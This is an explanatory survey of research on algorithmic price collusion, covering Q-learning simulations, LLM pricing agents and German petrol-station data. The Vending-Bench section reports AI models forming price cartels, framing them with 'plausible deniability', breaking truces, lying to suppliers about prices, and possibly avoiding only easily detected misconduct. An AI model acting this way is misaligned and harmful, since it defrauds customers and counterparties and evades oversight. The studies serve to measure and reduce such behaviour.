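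Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel make a stronger version of this objection in *Artificial Collusion*. They find that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own goal. A simple calculation supports this. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, profit 100 rounds from now counts for 0.6% of profit today. A firm this impatient would not care about a payoff 850,000 rounds away, and a patient firm would be unlikely to lose profit to random prices for that many rounds without asking what it gained in return.

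They also point out that both competitors in the experiment must use the same algorithm and start at the same moment, whereas real sellers choose their software separately and can replace it. According to the 2022 working paper, there is "no immediate reason for alarm". Calvano and colleagues had themselves listed the lack of variety among the programs as an open question. It is unclear whether more variety would reduce collusion, though, because *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) found that unequal pricing technology can increase it.

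Better learning methods have weakened the objection that programs learn to collude too slowly. Q-learning is slow because it updates only one cell of its table per round and learns nothing about neighbouring prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested a more advanced class of algorithms in the same simulated market. In some runs they learned collusive prices much faster than the original programs, and each program's strategy was the best response to the other's.

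### How much depends on the settings

The results also depend on how firms set up their programs. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fall to the competitive level if short-sighted programs also calculate what they would have earned at every other price and update their estimates for all prices at once. A seller who knows the demand curve and can see the rival's price could do this.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in that study explored mechanically, and that programs that experiment at random learn genuine collusion. Their reply leaves open how much random experimentation is realistic. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude, and that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing. *Learning to Charge More* (2025),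 however, proves that under certain conditions high prices persist among Q-learning firms, and gives a lower limit on the probability that they emerge.

The number of possible prices also matters. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, and they settle on a steady collusive price if they have few prices to choose from. As the number of options grows, they increasingly end up in price cycles like those at petrol stations, which also keep prices above the competitive level.

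### Threat or habit?

In October 2026 Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. The high prices came back, and so did the drop and recovery after a forced cut. On average the price settled 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Two firms that both charged that price would have a profit index of about 86%, so the match with Calvano and colleagues is very close. (The price index is lower because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price.)

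They then stopped the programs from learning any further and checked whether the response to a price cut worked as a threat.

They forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. A seller protecting a cartel would have no reason to punish a price increase, yet in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival dropped its price just as it had after a price cut. They also matched each program with a simple opponent that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut this opponent and lost the high price. When they paired programs from different runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level.

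In 89% of the pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same final prices, which explains the recovery after a cut. These programs would have returned to those prices after any disturbance. Even pairs with random numbers in their tables returned 70% of the time, although they took 14 rounds instead of five.

Finally, they calculated the most profitable way to play against each frozen partner. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy lost money in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the original finding. But the best long-run plan earned 17.5% more than the learned strategy. They concluded that collusion survives because the programs stop experimenting before they find that plan.

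Calvano and colleagues reported that their programs missed the best response by only 0.2% on average. That figure and the 17.5% can both be right. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, the 0.2% covers one improved move in the situations the programs normally reach, while the 17.5% comes from a whole plan that may leave those situations for good. Five pairs trained under the original, stricter stopping rule still left a gain of 10.4%.

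These tests seriously weaken the claim that the programs learned to make threats, but they do less to ease the worry about high prices. A seller can calculate the best plan only if it knows its partner's complete table, and in a real market it would have to discover that table by experimenting on a rival that keeps learning. Customers don't benefit from a profitable deviation that no seller finds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the prices are high and that the harm would be real, but they expect remedies to work differently. If the high price depends on a particular pair of programs, then a new competitor or a retrained program can end it, at least until the programs have adapted to each other again.

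### Twenty markets out of twenty-one

In another study from October 2026, Bichler and colleagues had seven standard learning methods compete in pairs. Each method faced every other method and a copy of itself, which made 28 markets, and each market ran for ten million rounds. The goods were identical, as in the first kettle example, so the cheaper seller took all the customers.

Prices ended at the competitive level, or as close to it as the list of prices allowed, in 20 of the 21 markets without a method called upper confidence bound (UCB), but in only five of the seven with it. UCB picks the price that could plausibly earn the most profit given its data, which favors prices it has rarely tried. When two UCB sellers competed, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the maximum.

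The only exception without UCB was a market between PPO, a method that gradually shifts towards actions with better long-run rewards, and a program that predicts its rival's next price from recent ones and plays the best response. The price in that market ended 46% of the way up. PPO is designed to take later profit into account, but it still priced competitively in five of its seven markets, so taking later profit into account doesn't by itself produce high prices.

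Part of the result follows from theory. Some of these methods ensure that a program could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. If both sellers in a market with identical goods use such a method, neither can keep a margin of more than one price step, which would be £1 a kettle if shops price in whole pounds.

Q-learning was not among the seven, so the contest does not contradict the 2020 experiment. Nor does the difference come only from the identical goods. Calvano and colleagues also tried perfect substitutes, and their index stayed above 77%. The choice of method seems to matter more than the market. The contest therefore says little about a market in which everybody happens to buy the same unusual program, and rather more about one in which sellers choose among ordinary ones. (Some language-model agents in the same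 study did keep prices high.)

Even the ordinary programs can take a long time to reach competitive prices. When two sellers each used the other's price to work out what every alternative price would have earned, they got there within 10,000 rounds, or five weeks at one price every five minutes. When only one seller did so, the median was 50,000 rounds, or nearly six months. Customers may pay too much for months or years before prices become competitive.

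### Programs that misread their own tests

Another paper called *Algorithmic Collusion*, by Hansen, Misra and Pai, had already described in 2021 the likely reason two UCB sellers kept prices so high. Its sellers run price experiments and ignore what competitors charge.

Suppose the two shops now sell different kettles, still at a cost of £20, and each sells

110 − 2 × its own price + the other shop's price

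In an example with two competing shops, the competitive price is £50 and the monopoly price is £65. A shop loses two sales if it alone raises its price by £1, but only one if both shops do. A pricing program that cannot see the other shop's price attributes either loss to its own price change. If the two programs always happen to test high prices in the same weeks and low prices in the same weeks, each estimates that customers are half as sensitive to price as they really are, which makes £65 look like the best price. If the tests are unrelated, the programs estimate the sensitivity correctly and settle at £50. If the other shop's price moves in the same direction by an average of 50p for each £1 change in the first shop's, they settle at £56.

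Two copies of the same program can easily end up setting the same prices. UCB makes no random choices, so two sellers that get the same results will choose the same next price. Hansen and colleagues found that this happens when sales depend mostly on price and little on chance. Prices can then reach the monopoly level. If sales are very noisy, the two programs get different results, they stop testing the same prices, and prices end up competitive.

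In May 2026, Baek, Farias and Wu showed in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that prices can end up above competitive levels even when sellers don't run identical programs in lockstep. They studied a method they consider much closer to business practice. Each firm fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that looks best on that line, adds the new result to its data and repeats. The firms start by setting random prices independently of each other.

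Suppose both kettle shops start with random prices around £40. Each shop's program estimates that a £1 rise loses two sales, and calculates a best price of £47.50, with predicted sales of 55 kettles. But both shops raise their prices to £47.50, so each sells 62.5. From the new data, each program estimates that customers are less sensitive to price than the earlier data suggested, and raises its price again. This estimate is misleading because the two prices rose together.

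The final price depends on where the shops start. Baek and colleagues proved that if all sellers start from the same average price and the random tests are small, prices rise to the monopoly level whenever that average is below the competitive price. In the kettle example, shops that start at £40 end up at £65. If they start between the competitive and monopoly prices, say at £55, the price stays there. If they start above £65, it falls to £65. A history of fierce competition can therefore lead to a higher final price than a history of milder competition.

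Sellers with different starting averages also end above the competitive price if the averages are similar enough and on the same side of it. For two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible starting points meet these conditions. Sellers who start elsewhere end above the competitive price if they later repeat their tests around the prices they reached. The team also simulated apartment rents in Greater Boston using estimates of real demand. Rents went above the competitive level fairly quickly, and the effect was strongest when landlords had tested similar rents.

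All this depends on the testing ending. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares "oblivious" sellers, who ignore rivals' prices, with "informed" sellers, who include them in their estimates. If oblivious sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, they end up at competitive prices but keep losing revenue to the tests. If they reduce their experiments too quickly, the outcome depends largely on chance. In three simulations with the same settings, prices ended near the competitive level, near the monopoly level and in between.

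Wu and Zeevi doubt that sellers would stay oblivious. Suppose both kettle shops have reached £65, where each earns £2,025 a week. An informed shop could earn about £2,278 by charging £53.75, while the other shop's profit would drop to about £1,519. In the markets they analysed, informed sellers always earn more than oblivious ones, so every seller has a reason to become informed. Once all of them are, prices are competitive. This argument is strong for sellers who can easily see their rivals' prices, as on Amazon. It is weaker for landlords and others whose rivals' actual prices are hard to find, and for any firm that has never compared its software with an alternative.

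### Fast reactions as a promise

Programs can also raise prices without learning anything, if one reacts faster than the other. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) is based on this idea. According to Hansen and colleagues, the firms in that model know the true demand but update their prices at different times, and the resulting prices can differ from the competitive ones.

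In the example of the two different kettles, suppose one shop sets its price once a week and the other has software that responds immediately with whatever price earns it the most. The slow shop knows that if it raises its price, the fast shop will raise its own part of the way, so it loses fewer customers than before. Its best price is £52.14, and the software then sets £50.54. Both shops earn more than the £1,800 they would each get at £50, and the fast one gains more (about £1,865 against £1,808).

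If the fast shop's program simply matches the slow shop's price, the effect is much larger. As with the identical kettles, the slow shop then gains nothing by undercutting, so its best choice is the monopoly price of £65. The software lets the fast shop's owner commit to matching. An owner who set the price by hand each week could not credibly promise this, because they would be tempted to undercut £65. The commitment works only if the fast shop sticks to the rule and the slow shop understands it. A price-matching repricer meets both conditions rather well, because it follows its rule until somebody changes the settings, and a competitor can discover the rule within a day.

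### Traders that hold back

Slow learning matters least in financial markets, where programs can interact millions of times in days or even hours. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in a standard model of a securities market with Q-learning programs.

Such traders collude by buying and selling less. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at £100 is worth £110, and every 100 shares they buy push the price up by £1. If each trades for itself, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to £106.67 and each earns about £1,111. If each buys only 250, the price stops at £105 and each earns £1,250. But a trader who expects the other to buy 250 could make about £1,406 by buying 375, so each is tempted to break the arrangement, just as sellers of a £60 kettle are tempted to undercut each other.

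The simulated market also contains noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, a market maker who sets the price, and investors who ignore short-term news. The programs don't receive each other's orders, only the latest price and value and what the share turned out to be worth last time. They still earned more than competitive profits over a wide range of conditions, and did so in two different ways.

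When there is little noise and there are many inattentive investors, the price shows whether somebody has traded too heavily. The programs mostly trade cautiously, but after a large price move they all trade aggressively for a while, which eliminates the extra profit. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". Economists have known since the 1980s that human sellers who cannot see each other's actions could use such a price trigger.

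When there is a lot of noise, the price reveals too little for that, and the programs trade less aggressively because of a flaw in how they learn. If noise traders happen to buy on the same day as a program that trades heavily, the price overshoots and the program takes a large loss. It then sharply lowers its estimate of that action's value and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. After a lucky gain, the program repeats the action, and further results soon correct the estimate. Over time, the programs abandon aggressive strategies, and because they all make the same mistake, they all profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

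Only the trigger meets the strict definition of collusion, but other investors would see little difference. In both cases it was harder to trade without moving the price, and prices were further from the shares' true value. The two would need different treatment, because less noise weakens the learning flaw but makes the trigger work better.

Goldstein (2026) described a later model at the European Central Bank's annual forum. In it, programs that can plan ahead learn to buy together, create a bubble and then sell together, with a crash-like fall at the end. Both results come from simulations. Goldstein told the forum that there is too little data to look for the same behaviour in real markets.

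## Do AI agents built on language models fix prices?

A Q-learning program needs hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice to settle on a high price, but a large language model needs none, because its training text already contains a great deal about competitors, profits and price wars. If two of these models keep prices high from the first day, slow learning no longer protects customers.

### Two agents that see only prices

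Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether agents built on language models fix prices. They used the simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning. It has two firms, a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. Fish and colleagues have since extended the paper, most recently in August 2026.

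In the main experiment GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, set both firms' prices through two separate agents. Each round, the software sent each agent a text with its goal, the cost per unit, the highest price any customer would pay, and its own price, sales and profit and the rival's price for each of the last 100 rounds. The agent replied with its reasoning, a price and two notes, one for plans and one for insights. The software put these notes into the next round's text because the model has no memory between rounds. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept the notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them.

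The agents did not receive the demand formula or any hint that a program was setting the rival's prices. Their instructions did not mention cooperation, and they could not message each other.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions that differ by a few lines. Both make long-run profit the top priority and include a directive to explore many pricing strategies. The "profit prompt" adds that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The "sales prompt" allows risky experiments and includes the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

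Each version got 21 runs of 300 rounds, and each run was equivalent to 25 hours at one price every five minutes. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the firms earned 55% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and total profit was close to the maximum.

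The reminder in the sales prompt contained no new information. The researchers asked fresh agents 20 times with each prompt whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and they said yes all 40 times. The emphasis changed the price. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competition.

### Price wars in the agents' notes

To study why the agents avoid low prices, Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and agents with the profit prompt wrote 60% of those 221.

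A model's stated reasons are not always the ones behind its answer, so the researchers tested whether the agent's notes affected its prices. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, such as advice against drastic price drops, and wiped its insights note. Then they asked for the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When they planted a sentence that recommended undercutting, the price was 0.038 lower. Wiping the insights can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions, because the researchers did it in both tests. Each kind of sentence had more effect on agents whose prompt leaned the other way.

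The text about price wars raises prices, but only slightly. With the sales prompt, the average price was about 0.22 above the competitive level, more than five times the effect of a planted sentence. But the test measured only the next price, and small increases could add up over hundreds of rounds.

The researchers also looked for rewards and punishments in the agents' pricing. If the rival's last price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the profit prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and an agent with the sales prompt charged about a fifth of a cent less. This is consistent with a scheme that punishes price cuts, as Fish and colleagues say, but the punishment is very mild. Under ordinary competition, a seller in this market choosing the most profitable price for the next round would respond to a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 4 cents. The agents responded less than that,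 so a rival had little to fear from undercutting them. The high prices may have less to do with punishment than with neither agent trying very hard to undercut the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso came to a similar view of Q-learning programs, whose high prices survived without a credible threat of punishment.

### Newer models and other instructions

Fish and colleagues then tried to remove the effect by making the agents less patient, since impatience should make high prices hard to sustain. They added to the sales prompt the principle that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price barely changed (1.685 against 1.689), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, makes the model reason about it more. The instruction also didn't specify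 how strongly to prefer earlier profit. A seller who values a pound next week at 99p today prefers money sooner but still has good reason to collude.

Random changes in demand made no real difference, nor did giving one firm a better product. When an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the sales prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the sales prompt charged less and earned more. A firm that noticed this might well rewrite its instructions, which would bring prices down somewhat. This result matters because most of the experiments pair identical agents, while real competitors would write their instructions separately.

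In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit prompt and the model's "high" reasoning setting. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Firms earned an average of 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would make, with a median of 60%. Two firms that both charged 1.79 would earn nearly 90% of it, so in some runs the agents must have charged very different prices, or prices so high that they lost too many customers. GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4, which got close to the maximum profit with the same prompt, but customers still paid well above the competitive price. In a follow-up paper, the team found the same tendency to varying degrees in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

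It also appears in bidding. In a simulated auction, two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should push the bids up to its full value. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the agents were told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often.

### What the agent gets to see

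The set-up includes the market as well as the instructions. Bichler and colleagues tested language-model agents in a more competitive market, where the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. In that market, most ordinary learning programs ended up at the competitive price.

Agents set up in the same way as those of Fish and colleagues received the full list of recent prices, including the rival's, and posted one price each round. Two such agents could keep prices high even though either would have won the whole market with a tiny price cut.

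In the cheaper set-up, the model only supplies probabilities for the next 25 or 50 rounds, and it reads a summary of how its own prices have performed instead of the full list. Two agents of this kind gave the opposite result, moving towards the competitive price.

The difference probably comes from what each agent can work out from its data. Suppose both kettle shops charge £60. An agent that reads the full history can see that the rival has stayed at £60 for weeks and plan to do the same. An agent that reads a summary learns only that £60 earned nothing in the weeks when the rival was cheaper, so it shifts its probabilities towards lower prices. Bichler and colleagues imitated this behaviour with a simple program that keeps most of its previous probabilities, gives more weight to prices that earned well recently, and only occasionally tries a few higher ones. This was enough to reproduce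 the competitive prices. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributes.

An agent that sets every price itself, at one price every five minutes, calls the model 288 times a day for each product, while one that works in blocks of 25 rounds calls it about 12 times. The cost of these calls gives sellers of cheap goods a reason to choose blocks, the set-up that turned out better for customers, but sellers of expensive goods can afford to have the agent set every price.

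Fish and colleagues point out that competitors could easily end up with identical instructions, because platforms already offer ready-made ones for pricing. But sellers who use the same model do not necessarily end up with high prices. The agents that read summaries competed, even though they were also paired with copies of themselves. A shared model seems to produce high prices only when the set-up makes a high price easy to recognise and hold. An inspector who looked only at the prompt and the sellers' choice of model could therefore miss the problem, as Bichler and colleagues warn.

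Asking a model whether it would collude does not reliably show how it will set prices. In October 2024 Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers. It answered with a clear no and added that coordinating prices is illegal in many places. Yet GPT-4 also set the high prices in their main experiment.

### Anchor and harvest

Real sellers will not all use the same kind of software, so Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that reads full price histories with one that reads summaries, updates every round and cannot see its rival's price. Prices never settled but stayed high, in a pattern the researchers call anchor-and-harvest.

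For example, the first kettle shop could post an anchor price of £60. The second shop's agent can't see that price, but it learns from its own profits that it sells plenty at £59 and nothing above £60. So it stays at £59, sells 41 kettles a week and earns £1,599, while the first shop sells nothing. Every fifth week is the harvest, when the first shop drops to £58, sells 42 kettles and earns £1,596. It then returns to £60 before the second shop's agent has moved far from £59.

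Over five weeks the first shop averages about £319 a week and the second about £1,279. Both would earn nothing at the competitive price of £20. Customers pay £58 or £59 throughout. The first shop can't undercut too often, because each week without sales pushes the second shop's agent towards lower prices.

Unlike the sellers in an Edgeworth cycle, the first shop raises its price again after a single cut, so prices never fall towards cost. An investigator looking for two sellers who hold the same steady price would miss this pattern.

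Language-model agents can also get a simple repricer to raise its prices. If a repricer always charges £1 less than its rival, an agent that raises its own price to £60 causes the repricer to charge £59. In the experiments, agents quickly found that they could raise prices this way. It works less well when a third seller ignores them both, because the repricer may then follow the cheapest offer, and popular products on Amazon often have many sellers.

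Sellers also have a more ordinary reason to adopt these agents. Both kinds of agent earned more than rivals that used standard learning programs, because those programs spend a long time trying random prices and the agents exploited this. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that use the rival's price to calculate what each of their own other prices would have earned.

Researchers have so far found some ways to reduce the effect. Instructions that mention undercutting lower the price, but not to the competitive level. Summaries of past profits work better when all the sellers use them, but one seller with a full price history can undo much of the benefit. Bichler and colleagues also cite recent work in which other changes to the set-up reduced or disrupted the high prices.

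### Agents that can email their rivals

Rival sellers can agree on a price in a single email, although each is still tempted to cheat afterwards. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has let models do this in a game called Vending-Bench Arena.

In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and one vending machine, and its score is the money it holds after a simulated year. It orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. In the arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. They have the information that their rivals are AI models, but human names hide which ones (TechFeed). Customers almost always buy the cheapest option. The results in 2026 varied a great deal from model to model:

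| Round | Models | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started every one, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined one in every game |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

The first widely reported cartel came earlier, in February. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, according to the fan site Claude World, and they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The news site Futurism wrote that the model went to extreme lengths to beat the competition.

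Claude Opus 4.8, which followed in May, formed cartels less often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but still did so knowingly, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run it considered in its reasoning whether somebody might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate by message, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against a rival that had left the agreed price, which is the kind of punishment that sustains collusion in theory and that the silent agents barely used.

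Claude Fable 5 went further. In one run it considered offering a rival a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", although earlier in its reasoning it had called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that in the company's other, internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high.

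Starting cartels did not help Fable 5 win. It finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the model that never joined one. If two machines agree on a high price and customers look for the cheapest drink, the third machine gets most of the customers.

### A one-cent betrayal

One such agreement broke down in the July round. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

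The arithmetic is the same as for the kettles. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day. If every machine charges $2.15, each sells ten and makes $6.50. If Sol alone drops to $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20 a day until the others notice. The sellers can't enforce an agreement made by email, because nobody can sue a rival for leaving an illegal cartel.

Across all the runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later proposed price floors anyway and suggested dividing up the products. Customers gain when a truce breaks, so working out how much they overpaid would require knowing how long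 each agreement lasted and how far it raised prices, as well as the number of cartels.

Sol won the arena competition with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed's summary of another news report. Several reports name the wrong winner. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, and TechRepublic also treats that figure as a competition result, but the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* shows that it is the model's solo score.

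Two months later, Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its two rivals didn't collude either. The three averaged about $26,600 a game, roughly 50% more than the July models had made with their cartels. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that collusion was a bad strategy, but it shows that models could refuse to collude and still make money.

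The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can train this behaviour away, or at least reduce it. But Opus 5.5 was still not always honest. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model do before.

### From a simulated machine to a real shop

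These games probably exaggerate what a company's pricing agent would do. The models' only goal was to make money. The instructions in the arena round for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, threatened to shut down agents that did not make enough, according to *Andon Labs*, a page in an unofficial digest of Anthropic's report on that model. In the July round, complaints to management got the automatic reply "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon" and led to no action. A company can write limits into the instructions, as TechRepublic recommends, starting with a ban on coordinating prices with competitors.

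The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5's reasoning treated skipping a payment to a customer as reasonable because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that colludes because it has concluded that nobody real will pay might refuse to do so in a real shop, but only if it recognised that the shop was real.

The reasons for good behaviour matter too. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it usually seemed to do so because it expected to be punished, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud. The company speculated, based on a single evaluation, that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect. If it is right, price-fixing is a particular concern, because an agreement between two pricing agents is much harder to spot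 than a false insurance claim.

Anthropic has used Andon Labs as an outside tester since at least Opus 4.6. When it released Opus 5 in July 2026, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, TechFeed reports. The arena results, which came out days later, don't contradict that claim, because a model can lie less often than its predecessors and still join a cartel whenever it can.

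There is still little evidence from AI agents that trade with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. One of the resulting shops had made four sales and lost $177, and another had made no sales and lost $81. Established companies already have the customers that agents like these would need before they could overcharge anyone. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Neither their experiment nor that of Bichler and colleagues tested those tools.

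A ban on contacting competitors would deal with the vending-machine cartels, and a log of the agent's emails would show whether it had obeyed. Neither would affect the silent agents, which sent no messages, broke no instructions and had nothing to refuse. Human approval might not help much either. Anthropic's blueprint for commerce agents lets the software prepare price changes for a person to approve. That person would surely reject a $9 bottle of water, but a price of $1.79 looks normal even if competition would have produced $1.47, especially when the shop next door charges the same.

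## Has pricing software raised prices in real markets?

Unlike in the simulated markets, researchers studying a real market usually don't know which program each seller uses or what the competitive price is. Petrol stations don't announce that they have installed pricing software, and nobody can observe what they would have charged without it. Economists have still measured the effect in a few places. The two most detailed studies, of German petrol stations and American apartments, both found signs that prices rise when competing sellers use such software. Both also had to consider more innocent explanations for higher prices.

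### Why a higher price doesn't prove collusion

Suppose one person owns both kettle shops and has charged £50 for years out of habit. The owner buys pricing software, which calculates that £60 is the most profitable price. Customers now pay a fifth more, and weekly profit rises from £1,500 to £1,600. The price rose because the old one was too low to maximise profit, not because of collusion, since the owner has no rival to collude with.

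Software may also follow demand faster than a person. If 20 more customers a week want a kettle at any given price, the best price for a single owner rises from £60 to £70. An owner who reviews prices once a year may stay at £60 for months, while software gets to £70 within days. Anyone comparing the two in those months would find that software "raised" the price by £10. If demand fell by 20 customers instead, the software would cut its price to £50 sooner than the owner would.

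Sellers also choose when to adopt pricing software. A landlord who opens new buildings in a booming city may buy it the same year, when rents there would have risen anyway. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) found in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that American apartment buildings with pricing software were on average 15 years newer than those without, and about twice as likely to be in the top quality class.

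Coordination and better forecasting should show up differently in the data. Unlike coordination, better forecasting helps even a seller with no competitors and gives sellers a reason to lower prices in a recession. To separate them, a researcher would ideally need prices, sales and costs in good years and bad ones, along with the name of each seller's software. The petrol study has very frequent prices but only a guess at who used software. The rent study identifies the software and has both rents and occupancy, but only once a year.

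### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government office, which passes the prices on to apps and satnavs. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets pricing software track every rival's prices as they change.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study what happened when pricing software became widely available in 2017. The records cover every station in Germany from 2016 to 2018, but they don't show which ones bought software. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier that many German stations chose.

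So the team looked for weeks in which a station's behaviour changed abruptly. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its members, describe four measures: how often the station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, a statistical test picked the week with the clearest break. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures had breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

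A station may buy software because its local market is changing, which would distort a simple comparison. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A decision at a brand's headquarters to support the software probably has little to do with conditions in one town.

The outcome they measured was the margin, the gap between the retail and wholesale price. The January 2021 version of the paper reports these changes, treating each postcode as a market:

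| Stations in the postcode | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two, both of which adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

Where both stations adopted, the pump price rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

The estimated margin increases have changed considerably between versions. Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper put the increase at 28% where both stations adopt. Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary, which uses the four signs of adoption instead of an earlier three, gives almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where all adopt, and Ershov gave 30% in a 2024 talk for the Marketing Science Institute. The average increase for a single adopter went from 9% to about 15%, while the share of stations counted as adopters fell from 30% to 20%. In every version, including the published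 one, margins rise only where a station has rivals, and in small markets only if every station adopts.

That pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone. A station with no competitor in its postcode should also profit from knowing when demand is strong, yet its margin didn't change and its highest prices fell. If the software were just better at predicting a rival's behavior, it should have helped a station even when its rival didn't use it. Brown and MacKay's model, in which both prices rise when a fast seller faces a slow one, would also predict some increase when only one station adopts.

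The stations' reactions also fit coordination. Where both stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also undercut the cheaper one less often. The two kettle shops are in the same situation when each program matches a cut within a minute, so undercutting is no longer profitable.

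The main weakness is that Assad and colleagues never confirmed that any particular station used software. A manager who starts watching a rival closely and changing prices by hand might produce the same breaks. Brands may also have changed other things when they adopted the software. If a headquarters also told its stations not to start price wars, margins would rise only where there were rivals to fight, which is what the study found. The team repeated its estimates using the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, instead of the brand's decision to adopt it. The results were similar, though somewhat larger, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

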